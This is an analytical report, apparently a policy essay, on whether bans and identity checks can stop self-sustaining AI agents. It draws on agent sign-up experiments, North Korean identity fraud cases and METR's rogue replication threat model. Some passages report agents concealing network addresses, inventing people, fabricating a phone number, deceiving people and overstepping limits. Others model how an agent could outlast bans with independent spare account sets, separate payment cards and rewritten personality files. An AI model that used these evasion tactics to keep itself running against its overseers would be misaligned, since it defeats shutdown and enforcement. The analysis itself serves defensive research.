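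An agent that signed itself Tenner wrote that it was a copy of Claude running on a rented server. Its operator had given it $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity verification or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

Tenner wrote that identity verification had blocked it zero times in twenty hours, because "It never got the chance." Other obstacles came first:

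| Obstacle | Where Tenner met it | What might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Substack, four Mastodon servers, most Lemmy sites and two domain-name services | A model that can solve them |
| Network reputation | GitHub and Hacker News, which distrust addresses in data centres | A more ordinary address |
| Account age | A Lemmy site that deleted a post because the account was under seven days old | Waiting a week |
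| Payment delays | Five payment and freelance services that take about two days to pay out | Waiting two days |
| Computing power | Reddit's sign-up page, which needs a full web browser | A server with more than 2GB of memory |

(Mastodon and Lemmy are social networks made up of many independently run sites.)

The last column, which is an inference, suggests that two of the five obstacles stopped Tenner only because it had a day to finish, and that a somewhat bigger budget would have removed a third obstacle. CAPTCHAs and network reputation would still hinder an agent with more time, but human operators already pay to get past both.

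The email also doesn't show that identity checks are unnecessary. Tenner's rules forbade the agent to defeat one, and payment companies commonly ask for identification before they release money. A platform that runs cheaper checks first will stop most applicants before they reach the identity check.

Hacker News let Tenner register but hid its posts from everyone else, according to the email. This is worse for an operator than an open refusal, because the operator may keep using a useless account without knowing it. The email is slightly inconsistent, since it also says that Hacker News refused Tenner's network address outright.

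Money was a bigger problem than identity on one site that welcomed agents. Tenner found a market where agents do paid tasks, and the site accepted it without an identity check. The only task that would have paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27, almost three times what Tenner had. The agent on PyPI was also short of money and couldn't pay for a phone number.

Tenner complained that websites have no way to admit a bot that wants to identify itself. It said it disclosed that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and that sites refused it just as they would have refused a bot that didn't. "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment", it wrote. The case of AISI's agent partly supports this, since that agent hid its network address and invented people, and it got onto GitHub. However, Cloudflare's temporary accounts do give agents an honest way in. Its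 arrangement with Stripe wouldn't help an agent that can't use its operator's identity.

The second email reports a survey of Lemmy sign-up forms. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 ask new users to write an application, and eight of those had put an instruction for AI models in the form. One instructs bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer a sum instead. Human applicants ignore this, so a model that follows the instruction identifies itself as a bot. Another site wrote its instruction in invisible characters.

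Those eight are only 3% of the sites that require an application, but the sites with such traps have about 13% of the users in the survey. The trap takes almost no effort to add and doesn't slow down honest people, except perhaps those who ask a chatbot to fill in the form. But it stops working as soon as models learn to recognise it, as the sender acknowledged. The sender added that only three of the eight traps ask for something software can check.

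### How long the accounts lasted

No agent in these cases had to keep an account for long. Anthropic's runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, Tenner's email covers 20 hours, and AISI's incident was over in four days. The cases therefore show that agents can open accounts, but provide very little evidence about *T*, the account lifetime.

Suppose that all of the GitHub accounts survived for three days, until AISI intervened. If an account faces the same risk of closure at every moment, its chance of lasting three days is

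*e*^(−3/*T*)

The chance of an account lasting three days is 65% if the average lifetime is 7 days and 89% if it is 26 days, the estimate from Google's phone-verified accounts. A handful of accounts that lasted three days could easily come from either kind of platform. Telling the two apart would require watching more accounts for weeks.

People also supplied the resources these agents used. AISI and Anthropic provided the computers and models, and Tenner's operator apparently provided a server, a model budget and a little money. If GitHub had closed every account AISI's agent opened, the agent would have lost one line of attack but kept running.

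## Whether identity checks make bans last

None of the agents in those cases had to show a passport. If a service ties each account to a verified person, an operator that loses an account needs another identity as well as another phone verification code. An identity should be much harder to get than a code.

How much that adds to the cost of a ban depends on how often the operator can reuse an identity. Suppose one identity costs *I* to forge, rent or steal, and the service accepts it for *k* accounts. The replacement cost then rises from *c*/*s* to

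*c*/*s* + *I*/*k*

An identity that costs $100 adds $2 to the cost of each account if it can verify 50 accounts, and $100 if it can verify only one. So a service gains little from asking for a passport unless it also limits how many accounts one passport can verify.

The service also has to keep a record of whom it banned. If it checks a passport, approves the account and deletes the record, it will approve the same passport again after a ban. Much of the argument about identity checks is about which records the service should keep.

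### What each check makes scarce

| Check | What the operator must replace | Who issues it | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Official papers in another name | A state | Legal name, date of birth and photograph |
| Face check | A face that matches the papers | Nobody | An image of the face |
| Payment record | A card and a history of paid bills | A bank or card company | Usually a name and billing address |
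| Device ban | A phone or computer | The manufacturer | The device's identifiers |
| Personhood credential | A credential, at most one per person from each issuer | A government or another trusted body | That the holder is a person, and whether the credential is new to the service |

AI has weakened document and face checks in particular. *Personhood Credentials* warned in 2024 that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of anyone holding a supposed driver's licence, and that fraudsters could buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Faces are still scarce, because each paid helper has only one, but a service can recognise a returning helper only if it keeps pictures of the people it has banned.

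A payment card by itself is a weak check, since customers can get virtual cards. A two-year record of paid bills is harder to replace because it takes that long to build, though a thief can take over an account that already has one.

Device bans suit phones better than AI agents. An agent on a rented cloud server has no device of its own, and a ban on the server might block whoever rents it next. People can also disguise their devices. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen North Korean workers do this since May. The workers reused the same disguised device for several jobs, which gave investigators a way to link those jobs.

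### How a personhood credential would remember a ban

A personhood credential would let a service recognise a banned user without knowing who the user is. An issuer first enrols each applicant by checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. A state, for example, could give one to everyone with a tax number. Enrolment needs a link to the physical world, such as a visit to an office, because AI systems can't pass as people offline.

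When the holder later signs up for a service, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that proves a statement without revealing anything else. The service also sees a pseudonym that works only there. In a simple design, the device computes

pseudonym = *F*(secret, name of service)

where *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards. The same secret always gives the same pseudonym on the same service, so the service can refuse a pseudonym it has banned. Another service sees an unrelated pseudonym, and the two can't match them even with the issuer's help.

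This privacy would prevent an AI company from using the credential to recognise an operator whom a rival had banned, so each company would have to catch the operator itself.

*Personhood Credentials* also recommends having several issuers, so that no single body can decide who may take part online. But each person can then get several credentials. If a service accepts credentials from four issuers and bans the credential along with the account, a determined person can return three times.

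Renewal is harder to get right. The paper proposes that credentials expire or that holders be verified again regularly, which limits theft and sale. But if each renewal came with a new secret, every ban on the old one would stop working. The issuer must therefore carry something over from the old credential, and anything it stores to do so is a small privacy risk.

### The checks at AI and cloud companies

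AI companies have begun to ask some customers for identity documents. As of October 2026, OpenAI may require customers to pass a check before using certain products, features or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Individuals need an original, physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Businesses may have to supply a registration number and official documents, and some customers need both individual and business verification.

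OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify several. In April 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Somebody renting out a passport could then have verified about four organisations a year. A broker who wanted 1,000 verified organisations within a year would have needed about 250 people then, and would need 1,000 now.

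Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have. The check therefore protects particular features, and a banned operator can presumably open an unverified account and use everything else. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Individuals need a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their registration details. The page doesn't set a limit on how many accounts one person can verify, so outsiders can't tell how well the check would stop a banned customer from verifying again. Neither company's help page names the models affected.

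Most of Anthropic's customers probably never have to go through the identity check, since resellers could hardly have opened thousands of accounts if each one had required a different passport.

Cloud companies also sell access to Claude, so an identity check on Anthropic's own service leaves a gap unless those companies run an equivalent check. Amazon's ordinary sign-up, which requires a payment card and a phone code, is much weaker than such a check.

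### What the law requires of computing providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to run customer identification programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls within the department, compared these to the "know your customer" rules in other industries. The checks would have covered foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, notes that providers would also have had to report certain foreign transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models.

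Under the Department of Commerce's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers, a provider would first have to work out which customers were foreign, and a foreign operator using an American shell company might look domestic. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

More recent American rules require customer checks for some exports of AI chips. In January 2026 the government made some licences for exports to China conditional on the buyer running "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register (2026)). More broadly, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, the administration has imposed such conditions country by country or case by case. The previous administration had planned a worldwide framework, most of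 which the current one formally rescinded in November.

The November rule is meant to close a different gap, customers' use of data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

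"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's measure of chip performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. An agent running on a single server with eight such chips would use about 1% of the threshold. The rule gives data centres a reason to identify their biggest customers, but it doesn't affect an agent that rents one machine or require anyone to identify ordinary American customers.

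### North Korean remote workers

Employers ask for much more identification than websites do. In the United States, they must check that a new employee has the right to work there, and many also interview applicants by video. Even so, North Korean programmers have gotten jobs at American companies by posing as other people.

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of North Korean IT workers, whose government takes an estimated 85–90% of their earnings. They typically work from abroad while a helper in the United States keeps the employer's laptop switched on at home. A house with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm. In the home of one American helper, Chapman, each laptop had a label naming the company and the stolen identity it was used for (Fortune, 2025).

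The best figures on cost come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Between about 2021 and October 2024, this group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The jobs brought in over $5 million. Six helpers in the United States received nearly $700,000, which works out at

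$700,000 ÷ 80 ≈ $8,750 per identity

or about $7,000 per company. A phone code costs about ten cents. The employers' checks therefore made a replacement tens of thousands of times more expensive, but the helpers' fees still came to only about 14% of the revenue.

Besides the use of a name, that $8,750 paid for the helpers to store computers for long periods, set up shell companies and open bank accounts. Borrowing someone's passport and face for a five-minute check on a website should cost far less, though the court documents don't give a separate price.

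Whether such a price deters anyone depends on what the account earns. If it brings in *w* dollars a day, the operator recovers the cost of the identity after *I*/*w* days. At $7,000, a programmer earning $200 a day recovers it in five weeks, while a spammer who makes $5 a day from an account needs almost four years. Identity checks can therefore drive out low-value abuse while doing little to deter well-paid fraud.

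In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges in a newer case against 14 people who allegedly held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025 and collected about $3 million. Otto reports that they used stolen or fabricated identities, and that one American allegedly lent his own name and a false driver's licence to help a worker get hired. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, adds that such schemes also use purchased identities. If prosecutors are right, the workers used false or borrowed identities to pass checks that most websites would find too intrusive to copy.

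Biometric checks don't solve this. The FBI has seen North Korean workers pay Americans to appear on camera, verify fraudulent identities, and supply urine samples and fingerprints. A fingerprint shows that a particular person turned up, but somebody else may do the work afterwards. The businesses that *Personhood Credentials* expects to form around its own proposal would work the same way, with people verifying accounts and then handing them to AI users.

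Still, the checks seem to have had some effect. The FBI attributes the growing use of paid helpers partly to better detection by companies. It advises employers to ask for a passport, several forms of identification or live verification. It says only that these measures can "raise friction", which is probably right.

Relying on helpers also leaves an operator more vulnerable than relying on phone codes, because police can arrest the helpers. In the first case, a judge sentenced one American helper to nine years in prison and another to seven years and eight months. Eight other defendants were still at large when the department announced the sentences in April 2026.

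The FBI says the workers have adapted to the raids by spreading their laptops over more homes. In October 2024, searches at eight places turned up more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per place. In September 2026, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas, and the whole operation yielded about 187 devices, or fewer than five per home. These figures fit the FBI's account, but two sets of raids are too few to establish a trend. CrowdStrike, which helped with the Texas operation, expected its effect to be limited and mostly local.

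All of this evidence comes from schemes that succeeded for a while and then got caught. Employers don't publish how many North Korean applicants they turned away, so the cases show that identity checks can fail, but not how often.

### Real-name rules

The Cambridge researchers linked the high price of phone codes in Japan partly to national rules requiring photo identification. Sellers also withdrew Russian numbers after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. These findings are about prices and supply, and don't show whether abuse fell.

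To measure the effect on abuse, researchers would need the share of fake accounts before and after such a rule, in that country and in similar countries without one. They would also have to check whether operators had switched to foreign numbers.

From 2007, South Korea's real-name rule required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that illegal posts hadn't fallen meaningfully and that users had moved to foreign sites. The result is discouraging, but the rule was an imperfect test of bans. It was aimed largely at insults and defamation, which many people commit under their own names, and verifying users achieves little if the site doesn't then ban the worst of them.

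### What honest users lose

A document check gives a platform far more information than it needs to enforce a ban. TechRadar reported that some users were worried when Anthropic introduced ID checks. Anthropic says it uses the data only to verify identity and doesn't train models on it. An outside firm, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, which reduces the number of copies, but Anthropic can still look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

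Identity checks are riskier for people with reason to fear their government. *Personhood Credentials* notes that two Chinese agencies proposed a national system in 2024 to connect people's online activity with their legal identities. It warns that other institutions may adopt invasive checks if AI-run accounts overwhelm them. The credential it proposes is a good alternative in theory, but a government that issues credentials might also force services to hand over their records, so the design has to make those records useless for tracing anyone.

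Stored documents also attract thieves. In 2011, while South Korea's real-name rule was in force, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the sites Nate and Cyworld. A breach like this can undermine identity checks on other platforms too, because it gives banned operators other people's identities to use.

A service could keep only a scrambled version of each document number, which is enough to recognise the document if it is used again. But passport numbers are short, so a hacker who knew the scrambling method could try every possible number. To prevent this, the service would need to mix in a secret key and store it somewhere safer than the scrambled numbers.

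Some honest people have no suitable document. OpenAI rejects photocopies, mobile driver's licences and IDs from unsupported countries. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from most countries but also refuses digital ones. Personhood credentials could help because different issuers could accept different evidence, such as vouching by people who know the applicant, but each extra issuer would also give ban evaders another chance to get one.

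Wrongful bans become more serious too. Somebody who loses an ordinary account by mistake can often open another without much fuss, but an identity-based ban would catch them again. The earlier rule for when to ban an advertiser can be rearranged to show what this does to the evidence a service should require. A ban is worthwhile when the probability of guilt, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

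where *L* is the harm of a wrongful ban and *H* the harm that a correct one prevents. If the two are equal, the service should ban anyone who is more likely guilty than not. If tying bans to identities triples *L* and leaves *H* alone, the threshold rises to 75%. A lasting ban should prevent more abuse, and if *H* triples as well, the threshold returns to 50%. But *H* won't triple if the abusers can rent new identities and only the honest stay banned.

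Appeals matter more under such a system, and current practice isn't reassuring. OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to override a verification result manually and gives no further details about individual decisions. In a forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complains that they passed the document check but were then refused without a reason or a second try. One complaint doesn't show how common this is. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form to people who still fail.

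Victims of identity theft could suffer most. In the October 2026 case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 victims. If a service bans the name on a stolen document, the real owner may be banned before ever signing up. The FBI warns employers that lists of banned names have this problem. Services could reduce the damage by letting bans expire, or by letting the real owner prove the theft in person.

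### Registering an agent openly

An AI agent that admits to being one fails all these checks however well it behaves, because it has no passport and personhood credentials are meant to exclude AIs. The agent called Tenner complained that websites' rules reward concealment. Strict identity checks would make this problem worse if agents had no way to gain access without hiding what they are.

The usual proposal is to tie each agent to a person. *Personhood Credentials* proposes verified delegation, in which a credential holder vouches for an agent so that it can show it acts for a real person without revealing who. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes a register that would name a person or company answerable for the agent. GitHub already does a simple version of this by letting each person keep one machine account alongside their own.

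Under either proposal, a ban must apply to the agent's owner to work. If a service banned only the agent's identifier, the owner could start an identical agent under a new identifier a minute later. But if someone runs five agents and one malfunctions and sends spam, banning the owner immediately would also shut down four agents that did nothing wrong. A sensible service would probably close the faulty agent's account first and ban the owner only after repeated trouble, which gives a malicious owner a few attempts before the ban.

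The two proposals differ most after an agent has caused harm. With anonymous delegation, the service can refuse the credential, but the victim has nobody to sue. With a public register, the victim can find out who runs the agent, but everyone who runs one loses some privacy.

A self-sustaining agent has no owner to vouch for it, so it would have to deceive or pay someone, as the North Korean workers do. A person vouching anonymously might charge little, because they risk little beyond a ban from that one service. Anyone who put their name on a public register for a stranger's agent could be liable for whatever it did, and would presumably want much more money.

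## How far evidence about human operators applies to AI agents

A self-sustaining agent that can't trick anyone into vouching for it, or pay them to, has to use accounts with weaker checks. Most evidence about how long such accounts last comes from human spammers, propagandists and fraudsters, who use accounts differently than such an agent would.

### What a spammer and an agent need

A spammer can treat accounts as expendable. If a platform closes 100 of their 1,000 accounts, the spammer sends a tenth less spam until replacements arrive. An agent may need only about five accounts, but it can't keep working without all of them.

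| | Spammer | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts open at once | Hundreds or thousands | Perhaps five |
| How long each must last | Minutes to days | Weeks or months |
| Main services | Social networks and email | Email, hosting, payments and perhaps an AI company |
| Effect of losing one account | Slightly less spam | Possibly a complete stop |
| What remains after losing them all | A computer, a bank account and a legal name | Nothing, unless a copy runs elsewhere |

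Suppose an agent needs *m* accounts, and each faces the same risk of closure every day, independently of the others. If the average account lasts *T* days, the first closure comes after an average of

*T* / *m*

days. With five accounts that last 20 days each, the agent loses one about every 4 days. If half of all fake accounts survive for four weeks, the chance that five separate accounts all do is only about 3%. A spammer facing the same odds would still have about 500 of its 1,000 accounts.

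Losing one account may not stop an agent, though. If its server is still running, it can open a new email account and work on several registrations at once without getting tired. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one human intervention, which proved unnecessary. In a separate instance, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they noticed only when they read the logs.

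### Agents with and without their own model

An agent that uses a company's model can also lose its account with that company. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools and memory. About 50 kilobytes of text define such an agent, including its name, personality and goals, while a large model's weights take up about a terabyte. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text would upload in under a second, while the weights would take more than nine days.

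The small agent is therefore easy to copy, but every copy needs access to somebody else's model. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists four ways to stop one:

- The hosting company can shut down its server, unless the agent runs on a network that no single company controls.
- The model provider can refuse its requests, but it may switch to another provider or an open-weight model.
- Financial companies can cut off its money, though cryptocurrency is harder to block than a card.
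- Someone can exploit a security flaw in the agent's software, until its developers fix the flaw.

The first three routes are forms of account-level enforcement, and all depend on somebody noticing the agent. A quiet agent looks like any other web application that sends requests to an AI model. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered traffic to the big model providers the most reliable sign available to outsiders, but many legitimate developers produce the same traffic, so only unusual volume or timing stands out.

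An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware leaves almost no trace that outsiders can see. But one interviewee said a system near the frontier needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors. Few people have that many at home, so the agent would probably have to rent them and depend on a hosting company.

That dependence may not last. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto small devices within months, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*). An agent that could run on an ordinary laptop would not need an AI company or a specialised hosting company.

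### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model is the best-known account of how an agent might sustain itself without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* summarises its steps as earning money, acquiring computing power, maintaining copies and adapting to obstacles, which are much the same as the steps in METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication. METR later restated the danger as AI systems that can "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of people.

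This wording puts more weight on keeping resources than the 2023 definition did. An agent that opens a hosting account and loses it the next morning has acquired a resource but failed to maintain it. Tests that stop once an agent has a server therefore don't measure whether it can keep the server, which is what bans affect most.

Several later publications share METR's doubt that companies and authorities could shut such agents down. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the task potentially "extraordinarily difficult" and cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that copies a company believes it has retired could keep running as a "shadow population". Investigators could still trace these copies' actions to the company that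 first deployed them.

These warnings concern agents that have already spread. The first copies still have to get established, and in late 2025 METR thought the models it expected soon could not do this. In its tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, succeeded half of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated that OpenAI's models might reach 20 hours at most within six months, and considered even that too little for rogue replication. It noted that an agent would have to work reliably while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to catch it, and that agents which did well on software tests still made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine.

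METR's forecast expired in the spring of 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that models couldn't reliably pass identity checks to get cloud computing. By October, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). That is a big change from 2025, when models got stuck partway. But removing security steps makes the tests much less informative about bans, because METR expected agents to struggle with passing checks and evading fraud teams.

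There is also little sign yet of agents trying to establish themselves. METR (2026) reported in June that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

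### When an account pays for itself

An agent without a human backer has to pay for its own replacement accounts. Let *v* be what one account earns per day after running costs. One working account costs *c*/*s*, as before, so it pays for itself only if

*v* × *T* > *c*/*s*

If a working account costs an agent $10 and earns $0.50 a day, it must last more than 20 days to make a profit. If accounts lasted only 10 days, the agent would lose $5 on each and eventually run out of money.

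Running costs matter a lot here because an agent has to pay for the computing it uses. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million output tokens (fragments of words) a day, which would cost about $75. The next table shows how long a $10 account would have to last if the agent paid that much.

| Daily earnings | Net earnings, *v* | Lifetime needed to recover $10 |
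|---|---|---|
| $75 | $0 | It never recovers the cost |
| $75.50 | $0.50 | 20 days |
| $80 | $5 | 2 days |
| $150 | $75 | About 3 hours |

The price of a replacement account determines whether an agent can keep operating only if the agent barely breaks even. An agent earning $70 a day could not cover its costs even if no platform banned it, while one earning $150 could replace its account every day. A spammer can wait out a bad month more easily than an agent can, because the spammer's accounts cost almost nothing while they sit idle.

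The $75 daily running cost isn't fixed. In the App Store experiment, the agent reorganised its work to cut its costs tenfold, without being asked. If an agent could do the same here, its running costs would fall to $7.50 a day, and it would net $0.50 by earning $8. An agent that used stolen API keys or hijacked computers would pay even less.

Platforms can also make the condition harder to meet by delaying payment. If a payment company holds earnings for *h* days and keeps whatever it is holding when it closes an account, an account that lasts exactly *T* days must satisfy

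*v* × (*T* − *h*) > *c*/*s*

With a 14-day hold, the agent that nets $5 a day needs its account to last more than 16 days instead of 2. Raising the account's price from $10 to $20 would only increase the time needed from 2 days to 4. A hold is therefore a better defence against agents that earn well, though honest freelancers would also have to wait for their money.

Even a profitable agent can fail if it starts with too little cash. The agent Tenner had $4.75, too little to buy a $10 account. An agent with $30 could buy three. If 30% of new accounts close before they earn anything, it has a 2.7% chance of losing all three and going broke. A human operator who goes broke can take another job and try again next month.

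The biggest unknown is *v*. Bollinger and colleagues describe research on agents' finances as limited. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that agents have tried trading on prediction markets, doing gig work, launching cryptocurrency tokens and applying for jobs, and that many of these attempts fail but some succeed. Its author warns that hype is hard to separate from fact, partly because some people earn their money by selling guides to profiting from agents.

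### How one ban can spread

The survival condition treats accounts as separate, but an agent's accounts depend on each other. If an agent loses an email account, the hosting account registered with it stays open, but the agent can no longer receive login codes, password resets or warnings about unpaid bills. The next security check could then lock the agent out of its own server. If that server also held the only copy of the agent's passwords, the agent would lose everything else too.

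A shared payment card creates a different weakness, because a company that bans one account can look for others with the same card. Suppose an operator has 20 accounts with one company, and each week the company has a 10% chance of catching any given account without using its links to the others. When it catches one, it closes every account that shares the card.

| Arrangement | Average accounts lost in a week | Chance of losing all 20 |
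|---|---|---|
| 20 cards, one account each | 2 | Practically zero |
| 4 cards, five accounts each | 8.2 | 2.8% |
| 1 card for all 20 accounts | 17.6 | 88% |

The company is equally good at spotting abuse in all three cases, but it does much more damage in the last one because a single mistake exposes the whole group. Separate cards cost more, so an agent with little money would be more likely to reuse one.

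This kind of linkage normally works only within one company, but if the bank cancels the card, every company that charges it will eventually stop providing service.

Spare accounts help only if they share nothing with the ones in use. Suppose a complete set of accounts lasts 20 days on average. An agent with one set would stop after about 20 days. If it had two independent sets, with a copy running on each, and the surviving copy needed an average of one day to replace a lost set, the agent would stop only if the second set failed before the replacement was ready. It would then last about 230 days on average, more than ten times as long.

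If the replacement took 10 days instead of one, the agent would last only about 50 days. Slow sign-up therefore means the agent lasts much less time, even when it doesn't keep the agent out permanently. If both sets used the same card, so that catching either one exposed both, the agent would last about 10 days, half as long as with no spare.

An idle spare account also raises the amount an agent must earn. In the earlier example, an agent that nets $0.50 a day would have to replace two $10 accounts instead of one, so each would need to last more than 40 days for the agent to make a profit. A spare that runs a second working copy of the agent could earn back its price, but it would also give the company more activity to examine.

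### Why past bans may overstate the constraint

Past bans worked partly because human operators lost followers and perhaps became discouraged. These effects may not matter to an agent, which can start a new copy from the same text files with its instructions intact.

*Personality Self-Replicators* warns that bans could also select for agents that are better at surviving them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents happen to be built in a way that companies can't detect, and that companies shut down half of the others each week. After seven weeks, about 8 ordinary agents are left, along with all 10 hidden ones. The population has fallen by 98%, but most of the survivors are the kind that bans don't catch. If the hidden agents could double every week, there would be 1,280 of them by then.

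Human groups also adapt under pressure. The post gives the example of Emotet, a malware network that authorities from eight countries took down in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year. Emotet's human operators had to rebuild it, whereas agents could immediately copy whatever worked, so they might adapt within days. Nobody has measured this in real conditions, and changes to an agent's files could just as easily make it worse at its job.

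An agent may also be able to get hosting without an account. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models broke into other machines and copied themselves there. The owner of a hijacked machine can wipe it, but must first notice the break-in. The history of computer viruses would be a better comparison for such an agent than the history of account bans, which mostly doesn't fit.

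Some companies also offer free hosting, as *Personality Self-Replicators* points out. A working account could then cost almost nothing, though signing up would still take effort. Free servers are usually weak, but an agent doesn't need a powerful one if its model runs on a provider's servers.

### Why past bans may understate the constraint

Other differences can make enforcement more effective against agents than against people. An agent that has lost its only server or its only source of a model can't plan a return, as a banned person can. Past studies of ban evasion could only follow people who were able to come back, so they include no case comparable to an operator that stops existing.

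The services an agent needs are also stricter than the ones spammers usually abuse. Payment companies lose money when they admit a fraudster, so they have more reason than social networks to be strict. The low price of phone verification codes is therefore poor evidence of what an account that can receive money for months would cost.

Copies of one agent may also be easier to recognise than a group of people. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that recorded how visitors connected, moved the mouse, typed and scrolled. A simple classifier distinguished six kinds of web agent from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three page requests, it scored over 60% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

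*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify the model behind an agent from its clicks, scrolling and timing. The study covered 14 models using the same browser software for shopping and research tasks. The classifier's F1 score was 96% for the model it recognised best and 45% for the one it recognised worst, compared with about 7% for guessing. Adding random pauses made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on traces with pauses largely restored its accuracy.

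Both methods identify a type of agent, not its operator, so they can't show on their own that two accounts belong to the same operator. Suppose a hosting company has 100,000 customers whose agents use the same model and software, and 50 of those accounts belong to one rogue agent. Even a classifier that identified the model and software perfectly would flag all 100,000 accounts, 1,999 innocent ones for each one belonging to the rogue agent. The second method also did little better than chance when its classifier was trained on one browser program and tested on another, although training on both brought the scores back up to between 74% and 81%.

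Model providers might do better with more specific clues, such as an agent's personality file. Copies of an OpenClaw agent presumably send much the same file with their requests, and few honest customers would send that exact text. A provider that found one copy could search for the others and close all their accounts together. An agent could rewrite the file for each copy, but it would have to think of this before the first ban, and small changes might not be enough to avoid detection.

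Anthropic linked accounts by their payment methods and requests, but people had organised those accounts. Companies haven't published how often they link agents this way. Agents might be worse than people at keeping their copies from being linked, since the copies would probably all make the same mistake.

### The missing measurements

Much of this comparison turns on numbers that nobody has published. The table shows how each would change the picture.

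| Measurement | Bans constrain agents more if | Bans constrain agents less if |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of hosting, email and payment accounts that agents open themselves | Most close within days | Most last for months |
| Net daily earnings without human help | Agents barely cover their running costs | Agents earn far more than an account costs |
| Time an agent needs to replace a lost account | It takes weeks | It takes minutes |
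| Share of an agent's copies that a company finds after catching one | Companies usually find them all | Each ban catches a single copy |

An agent that needs a hosting account to run is more exposed to losing one account than a spammer with a thousand accounts, however long accounts last on average. But the added exposure could be anything from a minor nuisance to a complete barrier.

Hosting and payment companies could use their own records to measure how long agents' accounts last, if they could tell which customers were agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes testing whether an agent can open an account with a hosting service, pay for it and keep itself running there for a week. To learn about bans, testers would also have to close one of the agent's accounts partway through, with the hosting company's agreement, and time how long the agent took to recover.
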